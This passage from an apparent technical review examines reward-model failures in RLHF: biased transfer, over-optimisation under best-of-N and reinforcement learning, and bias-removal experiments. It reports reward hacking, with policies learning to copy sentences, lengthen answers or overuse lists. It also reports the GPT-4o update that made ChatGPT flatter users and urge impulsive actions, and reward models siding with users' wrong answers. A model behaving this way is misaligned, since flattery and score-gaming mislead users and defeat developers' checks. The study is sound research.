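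The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and retrained the reward model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark changed by no more than the margin of error. A fairly small set of labels therefore had a large effect on accuracy for unfamiliar prompts, even though the model also trained on the remaining Arena votes.

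The new score is still far below the unmodified Skywork-Llama-8B's 96.3%. The reward model might also have learned to favour refusals even when a request is harmless. Its steady accuracy on other subsets is some evidence against this, but the problem wouldn't show up in those subsets if they seldom include refusals. A better test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, each with a refusal and a useful answer.

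### Judgments that vary with the subject

A reward model's good behaviour in one area often does not predict good behaviour in another. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, looking most closely at five reward models that had done well on the original RewardBench. They converted existing datasets on safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning into pairs with a preferred response.

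| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

Skywork-8B is an earlier model than the Skywork-Llama-8B in the harmful-advice experiment. The models' ranking changes from column to column. Eurus-RM-7B is the best of the five on moral norms and the worst on safety, while INF-ORM-70B leads on RewardBench but on none of the other tests.

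Reward models can also be uneven within a single skill, such as avoiding stereotypes. Given a short context, the leading models tended to score continuations that contradicted stereotypes higher for race and religion, but stereotypical ones higher for gender and occupation. Across 24 models, those with better RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes somewhat less (−0.37). An average over all the categories can look neutral because these opposite tendencies cancel. The difference between categories may arise because the models' training comparisons penalized racial stereotypes more often or more clearly, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested finished models and can't trace it to the data.

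Some apparent failures of transfer come from the test itself. INF-ORM-70B scored the more pleasant of two situations higher only 41.7% of the time (chance is 50%) when the prompt didn't ask for a pleasant situation, and 69.3% of the time when it did. On everyday moral judgments with properly matched pairs, a clearer prompt raised its accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. A reward model scores a response as an answer to a prompt, so the prompts in a new dataset have to specify what a good answer is before low accuracy can count as a failure to generalise.

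### Annotators who supplied no training data

New annotators can disagree with a reward model even on familiar subjects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, when they developed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human comparisons. They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. They also asked other people, who had supplied no training data, to compare InstructGPT's responses with those of the original GPT-3. These people preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did.

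The researchers also tested the reward model directly by dividing the annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on annotators from the training groups and 69.6% on the held-out group. The small gap suggests that the model did not just learn the tastes of individual contractors. But the held-out annotators came from the same pool, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts the choices of a different population. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more study.

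Ziegler and colleagues had already warned about evaluating a system with the people who trained it. If the system does well, that shows the reward model fits those people, but not that their choices capture what matters. Improving annotation quality can make this test even easier to pass, because training annotators reduces noise but also makes them more interchangeable. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their annotators until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

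How well a reward model predicts new annotators' preferences depends on who they are. Suppose 82% of a pool of annotators prefer lists to paragraphs, roughly the share Movva and colleagues estimate for Community Alignment, and the reward model always scores lists higher. New annotators from the same pool would agree with it 82% of the time. In an evenly divided group, agreement would fall to 50%, even if the subject and the responses stayed the same.

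One remedy is to learn a little about each new annotator. Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to the annotators in Community Alignment who had judged the fewest conversations, then applied it to those who had judged the most. For each person in the second group, they adjusted only the weight for preferring paragraphs over lists. After 16 conversations per person, this raised the AUC on that person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically reliable gain. Adjusting only this weight also avoids tailoring political content to each user, which the researchers consider riskier than tailoring the format.

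Hedges are worded differently in a new language, and readers may also feel differently about hedging. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its instruction training data. That is encouraging, but it concerns the policy rather than the reward model, and following an instruction is an easier test than matching the tastes of another language's speakers. M-RewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests reward models directly on multilingual tasks.

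### Responses from unfamiliar language models

A reward model might also respond to the habits of whichever language model wrote a response. Fein and colleagues tested for this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They calculated how probable each language model found a response, taking the average log probability per byte of text. From this they subtracted the median of the same measure for the other nine:

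style match = log probability per byte under one model − median for the other nine

If one language model gives a response a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median for the others is −0.60, the style match is +0.10, meaning the response is more typical of that model's writing than of the others'. Subtracting the median corrects for text, such as stock phrases, that is probable under every language model.

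The researchers then correlated the style match with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 responses by 24 language models to real users' prompts. The table gives the average size of the ten correlations, followed by four of the individual results.

| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
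| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.23 |

An average correlation of about 0.1 means that a typical style match accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. The strongest individual result, a correlation of 0.37, accounts for about 14%.

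Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour styles from their training data, since these three families of language models supplied many of the responses in public comparison datasets. The results fit this explanation only partly. All five reward models favour the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including DeBERTa, which came out in 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. The reward models also do not consistently favour the language model they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B was built from Qwen3-8B, but its correlation with that model's style is only 0.06, and the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of its own starting model is −0.05.

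Another possibility is that responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B are better, or share a feature such as clear formatting that all the reward models favour, in which case some of the correlation would reflect a justified preference. The researchers got similar results when they changed the set of language models and the method of calculation, but neither change separates style from quality. A better test would be to rewrite one response in the styles of several language models and have people confirm that the content was equally good.

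This analysis also doesn't show how well a reward model judges writing from a language model that was absent from its training comparisons. A direct test would train a reward model on responses from some language models and measure its agreement with people on responses from others. The harmful-advice experiment comes close to this test for one preference, because the reward models learned it from DeepSeek's writing and applied it to Claude's. But the researchers used similar instructions to produce both sets of responses, which may have made them more alike than two language models' ordinary answers would be.

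### What decides how far a pattern spreads

As with hedging and deflection, the comparisons don't determine which rule a reward model learns, because 1,000 medical pairs fit "prefer harmful advice" as well as "prefer harmful medical advice". Puri and Prakash cite work on language models by Soligo and colleagues that may explain why training tends to produce the broad rule. Soligo and colleagues found that training could produce a narrow solution, but that the general one had a lower loss for weights of the same overall size. If a network already represents bad advice similarly in medicine and law, one adjustment changes its scores for both, whereas a rule for medicine alone has to combine a signal for bad advice with a signal for medicine.

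Preferences about hedging and length should transfer easily across subjects for the same reason. "I'm not entirely sure" looks the same in an answer about history as in one about arithmetic, and the three Skywork models usually penalised it on all four sets of questions. A length correction that Fein and colleagues derived from mathematics problems also weakened the link between length and DeBERTa's scores on general prompts, which suggests that the network represents length similarly across subjects. If a reward model recognises condescension by phrases such as "most beginners", a penalty for it would probably apply wherever those phrases occur and miss condescension that is worded differently.

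Patterns that require a judgment about content transfer less evenly. AllenAI-Llama-8B often favoured a hedge on a doubtful fact but seldom on a wrong answer in arithmetic. Judging when doubt is warranted takes knowledge that a reward model may have in one subject but not in another. Topicality probably falls between these cases. Four of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined preferred a coherent continuation to an unrelated one in 87% to 95% of pairs, even though the coherent one was a stereotype and the texts were unlike ordinary chatbot answers. Recognising a complete change of subject takes little specialised knowledge, but deciding whether a point about sustainability belongs in an answer about boilers takes more.

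If a reward model has learned too broad a rule, a developer can narrow it by adding comparisons in which that rule gives the wrong answer. People like the eventual users have to make those comparisons, because adding more topics can't reveal a preference that the original annotators didn't have.

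## What happens when responses are selected for high scores

Selecting responses for high scores can expose a reward model to unfamiliar responses, even when the subject, the readers and the language model stay the same. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 64 responses, that response may be very good, or the reward model may have overrated it. Each extra candidate is another chance for a large overestimate.

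The training comparisons give little protection because they rarely include such high-scoring responses. If both responses in each comparison are drawn at random from the policy, only about one in 4,096 comparisons has both responses in the highest-scoring 64th, or about 15 in a dataset of 60,000.

### The arithmetic of best-of-64

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyse a simple case in which a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, quality and error contribute to a high score's lead over the mean in proportion to their variances, on average. The highest of 64 scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, that is about 3.3 points, of which only about 1.7 come from quality.

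The same reasoning applies to any feature correlated with the score. If score and length are jointly normal, selection raises the expected length by the correlation times how far the top score is above the mean. The figures below are all in standard deviations.

| Samples per prompt | Lead of the top score | Added length, correlation 0.10 | Added length, correlation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
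| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

If responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the highest-scoring of 64 will average about 214 words when length and score have a correlation of 0.10, and 270 words when the correlation is 0.50. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 had within-prompt correlations above 0.50, while the four newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested on general instructions had correlations no higher than about 0.13. Best-of-64 selection with one of the newer models should therefore change length much less.

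A penalty can nearly eliminate a feature in the same way. Suppose 40% of a policy's responses hedge, and those responses score one standard deviation lower on average. Only about 5% of the responses chosen by best-of-64 selection will then hedge.

These calculations assume that score and length are related in the same way among top-scoring responses as among ordinary ones. This is hard to check with ordinary comparisons because few of them include top-scoring responses.

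### Changing the policy itself

Best-of-N selection can only choose among responses the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. High-scoring responses that were once rare become typical, and training can then move the policy further in the same direction.

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the new policy writes, they take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then average the results. The unit is the nat. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is approximately

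KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 3.2 nats for 64 samples and only 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning often goes much further.

Ideally, reinforcement learning multiplies each response's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(β × score). If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, this raises the average score by β. With β at 5 and a correlation of 0.50 between length and score, average length rises by 2.5 standard deviations, from 200 words to 350 in the example above. Best-of-N selection would need roughly two million samples per prompt to reach the same average score. Actual training is less efficient than the ideal, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for a similar improvement.

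Ziegler and colleagues' "smart copiers", trained on 60,000 comparisons, are an early example of how far a policy can shift. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. A policy trained on reference summaries first and then with reinforcement learning copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news articles.

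Copied summaries were more often accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying policies' summaries were accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for the policy that copied less. But annotators preferred copied summaries to the reference ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, which convinced the researchers that the annotators were not judging the intended quality. If some annotators were treating copying as a quick sign of accuracy, as the researchers suspected, the reward model may have predicted their choices well, and reinforcement learning would have amplified their shortcut.

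### When more selection makes responses worse

When errors are independent and normal, stronger selection always improves quality, though quality rises by less than the score. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes among extreme responses. This can happen with length. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's preference for longer answers rose up to about 700 words and then declined. A reward model that had learned from short answers to score longer ones higher would keep raising the score past that point. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

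To measure the decline without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores and measured the results with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score's gain followed

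best-of-N selection: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first term describes the early improvement, and the second describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N selection is 1.15 at 64 samples, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000. A developer who stops at 64 samples therefore gives up little of the possible gain. If b is 0.1 instead, the gain at 60,000 samples is 2.16 and still rising.

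Larger reward models had lower values of b for both methods. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) helps explain the shape of these curves. It proves that, under broad conditions that best-of-N selection meets, quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger.

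### Repeating the experiment with newer models

The original experiment used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models built on Qwen3. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found that the highest gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of training comparisons.

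This growth is very slow. The square root of ln M rises from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000, and a further tenfold increase in comparisons would raise it only to 3.86. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3 nats. The exact formula is less certain, because plain ln M fitted almost as well in several tests and slightly better in two with noisy labels.

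Both experiments use the gold model's score as the measure of true quality. If the gold model scores answers higher for being long, extra length will show up in the results as an improvement. Tests with an objective measure avoid this problem.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used questions with known answers. A three-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question up to 512 times, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project chose among the responses. The researchers also tested a remedy that uses a small network, trained on ordinary responses to GSM8K questions, to predict the reward model's internal state. The network predicts poorly for unusual responses, so its prediction error can measure how unusual a response is. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

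| Questions | Reward model, best result at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | Score minus penalty for unusual responses, N = 512 | Least unusual response, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Selecting from 512 responses by score alone gave clearly worse results than selecting from fewer. On GSM8K, results rose and then fell in the same way with two small Skywork reward models from 2025, so the problem isn't confined to older reward models. Deducting points for unusual responses helped on all three sets, as we would expect if the reward model makes its largest errors on such responses.

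The last column shows that choosing the least unusual response, without looking at the score, did nearly as well as the combined method on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. At N = 512, the scores therefore added little useful information outside GSM8K, and on BigBench-Hard they lowered accuracy considerably. Some of the very low accuracy there may come from responses that didn't state an answer in the expected form, but selecting those responses would also be a failure.

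### What several reward models can and cannot fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed. They trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 for each task and model size.

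The 25 models had very similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16. They disagreed more when a policy was trained on one model's scores.

Averaging improved the selected summaries, as judged by a larger reward model. Those selected by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a group of five with the same pretraining and 90% for a group with different pretraining. The groups also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, though the larger model had learned from the same comparisons and may have shared some of their errors.

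Averaging can't remove an error that every member makes. Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, and a share s of that variance is common to all five models. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

s + (1 − s)/5

With no shared error, the variance falls to 0.2. If 80% is shared, it falls only to 0.84, and adding more similar models can't reduce it below 0.8.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. In the Reddit comparisons, the chosen summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but reinforcement learning with the group's average score doubled both the length of the policy's summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the source. In the dialogue assistant comparisons, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses used a list format, so annotators had shown no clear preference for it. After training, about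 half of the policy's responses used that format. Three of the five individual reward models produced a similar increase, and averaging them with the other two did not prevent it.

The direction in which responses change depends on what the reward models learned. When the models rated whether summaries were factually consistent with the source, policies wrote shorter summaries and left out more of the numbers, so the summaries contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

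Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same data extrapolate from it in the same way. A developer who treats agreement among the models as a sign of certainty will then be most confident where they are all wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

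OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each seemed beneficial, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping agreeableness in check. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI had said earlier that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on the company's forum).

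With a thumbs-up, the user rates one response without seeing an alternative, so the rating also reflects the question, the user's mood and whether the user bothers to click. In a pairwise comparison, both responses answer the same prompt for the same person, so these influences largely cancel. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan might have preferred a candid answer if shown both.

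Changing the weights of the signals can reverse the overall preference. Suppose the primary signal deducts 1 point for flattery and the feedback signal adds 2. Flattery loses 0.7 points overall if the weights are 90% and 10%, but gains 0.2 if they are 60% and 40%. In the second case, reinforcement learning will make flattery more common. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, none of the tests specifically measured agreeableness, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one partly repeated the signal the model had trained on.

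This account is good evidence of which signals OpenAI used, but weaker evidence of how much each contributed, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and it made several changes at once. The account also doesn't show that a reward model trained on comparisons would have caused the same problem, since OpenAI says the primary signal had been limiting that problem.

### How much regularisation and fresh comparisons help

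Developers usually limit how far a policy can optimise a fixed reward model. They penalise the policy for drifting during training, and they may collect new comparisons as it changes. Both measures could keep the effects of selection small.

The penalty deducts points in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. It prevents some failures. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in an experiment that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced strings of cheerful but meaningless words.

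Fluent text can still be bad. A programming error in one of their runs reversed both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the policy toward low scores while keeping its text close to natural language. Annotators had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

The penalty also leaves plenty of room for a change in style. Suppose a policy increases its use of lists from 8% of responses to 50%, as in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is

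0.5 × ln(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.92) = 0.61 nats

which is less than for best-of-4 selection. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats in their experiments on writing style. A limit tight enough to rule out the change in lists would also rule out most useful improvements, because the penalty treats good and bad changes alike.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not produce a higher gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues are more positive, since a better group of reward models and a suitable penalty each helped in their experiments. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, found that smaller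 models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length.

New comparisons between responses from the current policy reduce the reward model's unfamiliarity with them. From these comparisons, it can learn that a 900-word answer is no better than a 600-word one. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total movement d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the final gain, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant. Adding rounds doesn't remove the loss from ordinary random errors.

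Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the latest. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the effects may differ in size in current systems. Still, the experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons can correct much of a reward model's error.

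Annotators can express a preference about lists only when one response has a list and the other doesn't. If 8% of responses use lists, about 15% of random pairs will differ on this. The share rises to 50% when half the responses use lists, then falls to 4% when 98% do. A developer who waits to collect new comparisons until the policy nearly always writes lists will have few pairs that could correct it.

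New comparisons also can't correct a shortcut that annotators keep taking. In the summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. The new comparisons helped, since annotators preferred the resulting summaries about two thirds of the time to those of a policy trained without them. But the same training produced the policies that copied whole sentences, because annotators kept choosing the copied summaries.

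## Removing one learned pattern and what happens to the others

A developer who finds that a reward model has learned a shortcut, such as preferring longer responses, can try to remove it from the trained model instead of collecting new comparisons. The result also shows how the model represented the shortcut. If the preference for length disappears and the model's other judgments are as accurate as before, the model represented length separately from quality. If its other judgments get worse, the two representations overlapped.

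Fein and colleagues ran this experiment on the five reward models they had tested for length, hedging and agreement with users. It worked fairly well for length and hedging but badly for agreement.

### Finding a direction and removing it

A reward model computes its score from h, the list of numbers in its final layer at the last token. The method first collects h for many responses that have a feature and many that lack it, and averages each group. It then subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1, which gives the feature's direction, p. For every new response, it subtracts the part of h that lies along p before computing the score:

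new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

where α sets how much to remove. At α = 1, nothing along p remains. The method needs no retraining, and a few hundred examples are enough to find p. For length, the two groups were verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. For hedging, they were identical answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front.

Suppose h has only two numbers and a response's state is (3, 4). The scoring weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the length direction is (1, 0), removing it changes the state to (0, 4) and the score to 3.2. A second response with the state (1, 5) scores 4.6 before the removal and 4 after it, so it moves from below the first response to above it. The new order is better if the first response was merely longer, but if the first number also reflected how thoroughly the response answered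 the question, the removal has discarded information about quality.

The direction removed depends on the examples used to find it. If long responses average (5, 4) and short ones (2, 4), the difference is (3, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0). If the long responses are also better, the averages might instead be (5, 5) and (2, 1). The difference is then (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). These are the same as the scoring weights, so removing that direction would give every response a score of zero.

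Some of the success follows from the algebra alone. Subtracting the difference between two averages leaves both groups with the same average score, so the average penalty must vanish on the examples used to compute the direction. The informative tests are whether the penalty also vanishes on new examples and whether the reward model still scores good responses above bad ones.

### Length

The first test repeats the comparison of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions before and after the removal. Each figure is the percentage of problems on which the reward model scored the correct solution higher.

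| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B gained 19 points on verbose solutions and lost nothing on concise ones, as we would expect if it represented verbosity mostly apart from correctness. DeBERTa's fall from 83.7% to 46.6% doesn't indicate serious damage, because its original score depended on length, and it performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed, and its small gain could be due to chance.

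The direction came only from mathematics data, but it also worked on RewardBench 2's general prompts. On those prompts, the correlation between length and DeBERTa's score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the four newer models the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as a partial reversal of the models' penalty for verbosity. This interpretation fits the mathematics results, but a correlation pooled across prompts is weak evidence for or against it.

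Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correction. The researchers conclude that the corrected models were no worse than the originals, which they define as losing less than 5 points. They chose that margin because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's public ranking, so the leading model could fall several places and still count as no worse. The actual losses were much smaller. The two larger Skywork models lost nothing, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points.

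Best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems is closer to how developers use a reward model. Removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, a poor reward model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four good models changed by at most 0.2 points, which makes no practical difference. Even before the removal, their scores hardly varied with length within a prompt.

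For general instructions, Fein and colleagues found a new length direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. They then used a length-adjusted measure to compare the responses selected by the corrected and original models. For four of the models, the corrected version won between 51.5% and 54.4% of the time, but for AllenAI-Llama-8B it won only 46.2%. That model had slightly favoured shorter responses, and the correction nearly eliminated the preference. Perhaps the preference was partly justified. The longest responses from a small language model may also be rambling or repetitive. If so, the direction would include those faults, and removing it would make the reward model more tolerant of them.

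### Hedging and confidence labels

The table below shows the results of removing the hedging direction. The second and third columns give the accuracy each model lost when the correct answer had a hedge and the wrong ones didn't. The other columns give the percentage of cases in which the model scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one, averaged over the four question sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost, before | Accuracy lost, after | Direct preferred, model right, before | After | Direct preferred, model wrong, before | After |
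|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 40 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 99 | 63 | 91 | 39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 97 | 68 | 92 | 48 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 95 | 72 | 74 | 33 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 98 | 65 | 94 | 39 |

The algebra explains why the average penalty disappeared, but not why the remaining differences depend on whether the model was right. After the correction, all five models usually preferred the direct answer on questions they had got right and the hedged one on questions they had got wrong, much like the calibrated scorer in the Vanuatu example. The networks evidently contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a large fixed penalty for the phrase had hidden the effect of that information on the score.

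These tests used new questions but the same hedging phrase that was used to find the direction. To check other wording, Fein and colleagues looked at 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which the correction changed which response the reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction therefore covers more than one phrase, but the difference is modest and the ratings don't show whether the uncertainty was warranted.

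Accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, but the gap between the scores of good and bad responses sometimes did. In one Skywork model, the average gap shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Dividing every gap by four makes the reward's effect on the policy a quarter as strong, so a developer who kept the old training settings would weaken the incentive to give good responses along with the penalty for hedging.

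With confidence labels, the removed direction does carry useful information. The researchers removed the directions for "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" at different strengths. The table gives the correlation between a model's preferred label and whether the model was right.

| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
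| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two models built on Llama, where the directions for the labels overlapped with the model's information about correctness. Removing half harmed neither Llama model and helped one. The best removal strength therefore differs between reward models, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

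### Agreement with the user

For user agreement, the two groups were answers that matched the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. A good correction would stop a reward model from switching away from a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one, but still let it use a right suggestion when it would otherwise have missed the answer. The figures are simple averages over the four question sets, in percent.

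| Reward model | Switched to the user's wrong answer, before | After | Accepted the user's correct answer after missing it alone, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

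Every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. In the extreme case, AllenAI-Llama-8B, harmful agreement fell by 2 points and useful agreement fell by 54. On mathematics, this model became more likely to adopt the user's mistake (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the models therefore represent the two kinds of agreement similarly, and a correction that removes one also removes the other. By contrast, a classifier could separate verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly in the four newer models. Removing one direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B lowered the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B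 it fell only to 0.770, so that model must represent length along more than one direction.

### When suppressing one feature increases another

A correction can pass all of these tests and still have a bad effect on a policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a policy trained on corrected scores may rely more on another feature that the reward model favours. Three of the five researchers had worked on direction removal, so they are partly examining their own method.

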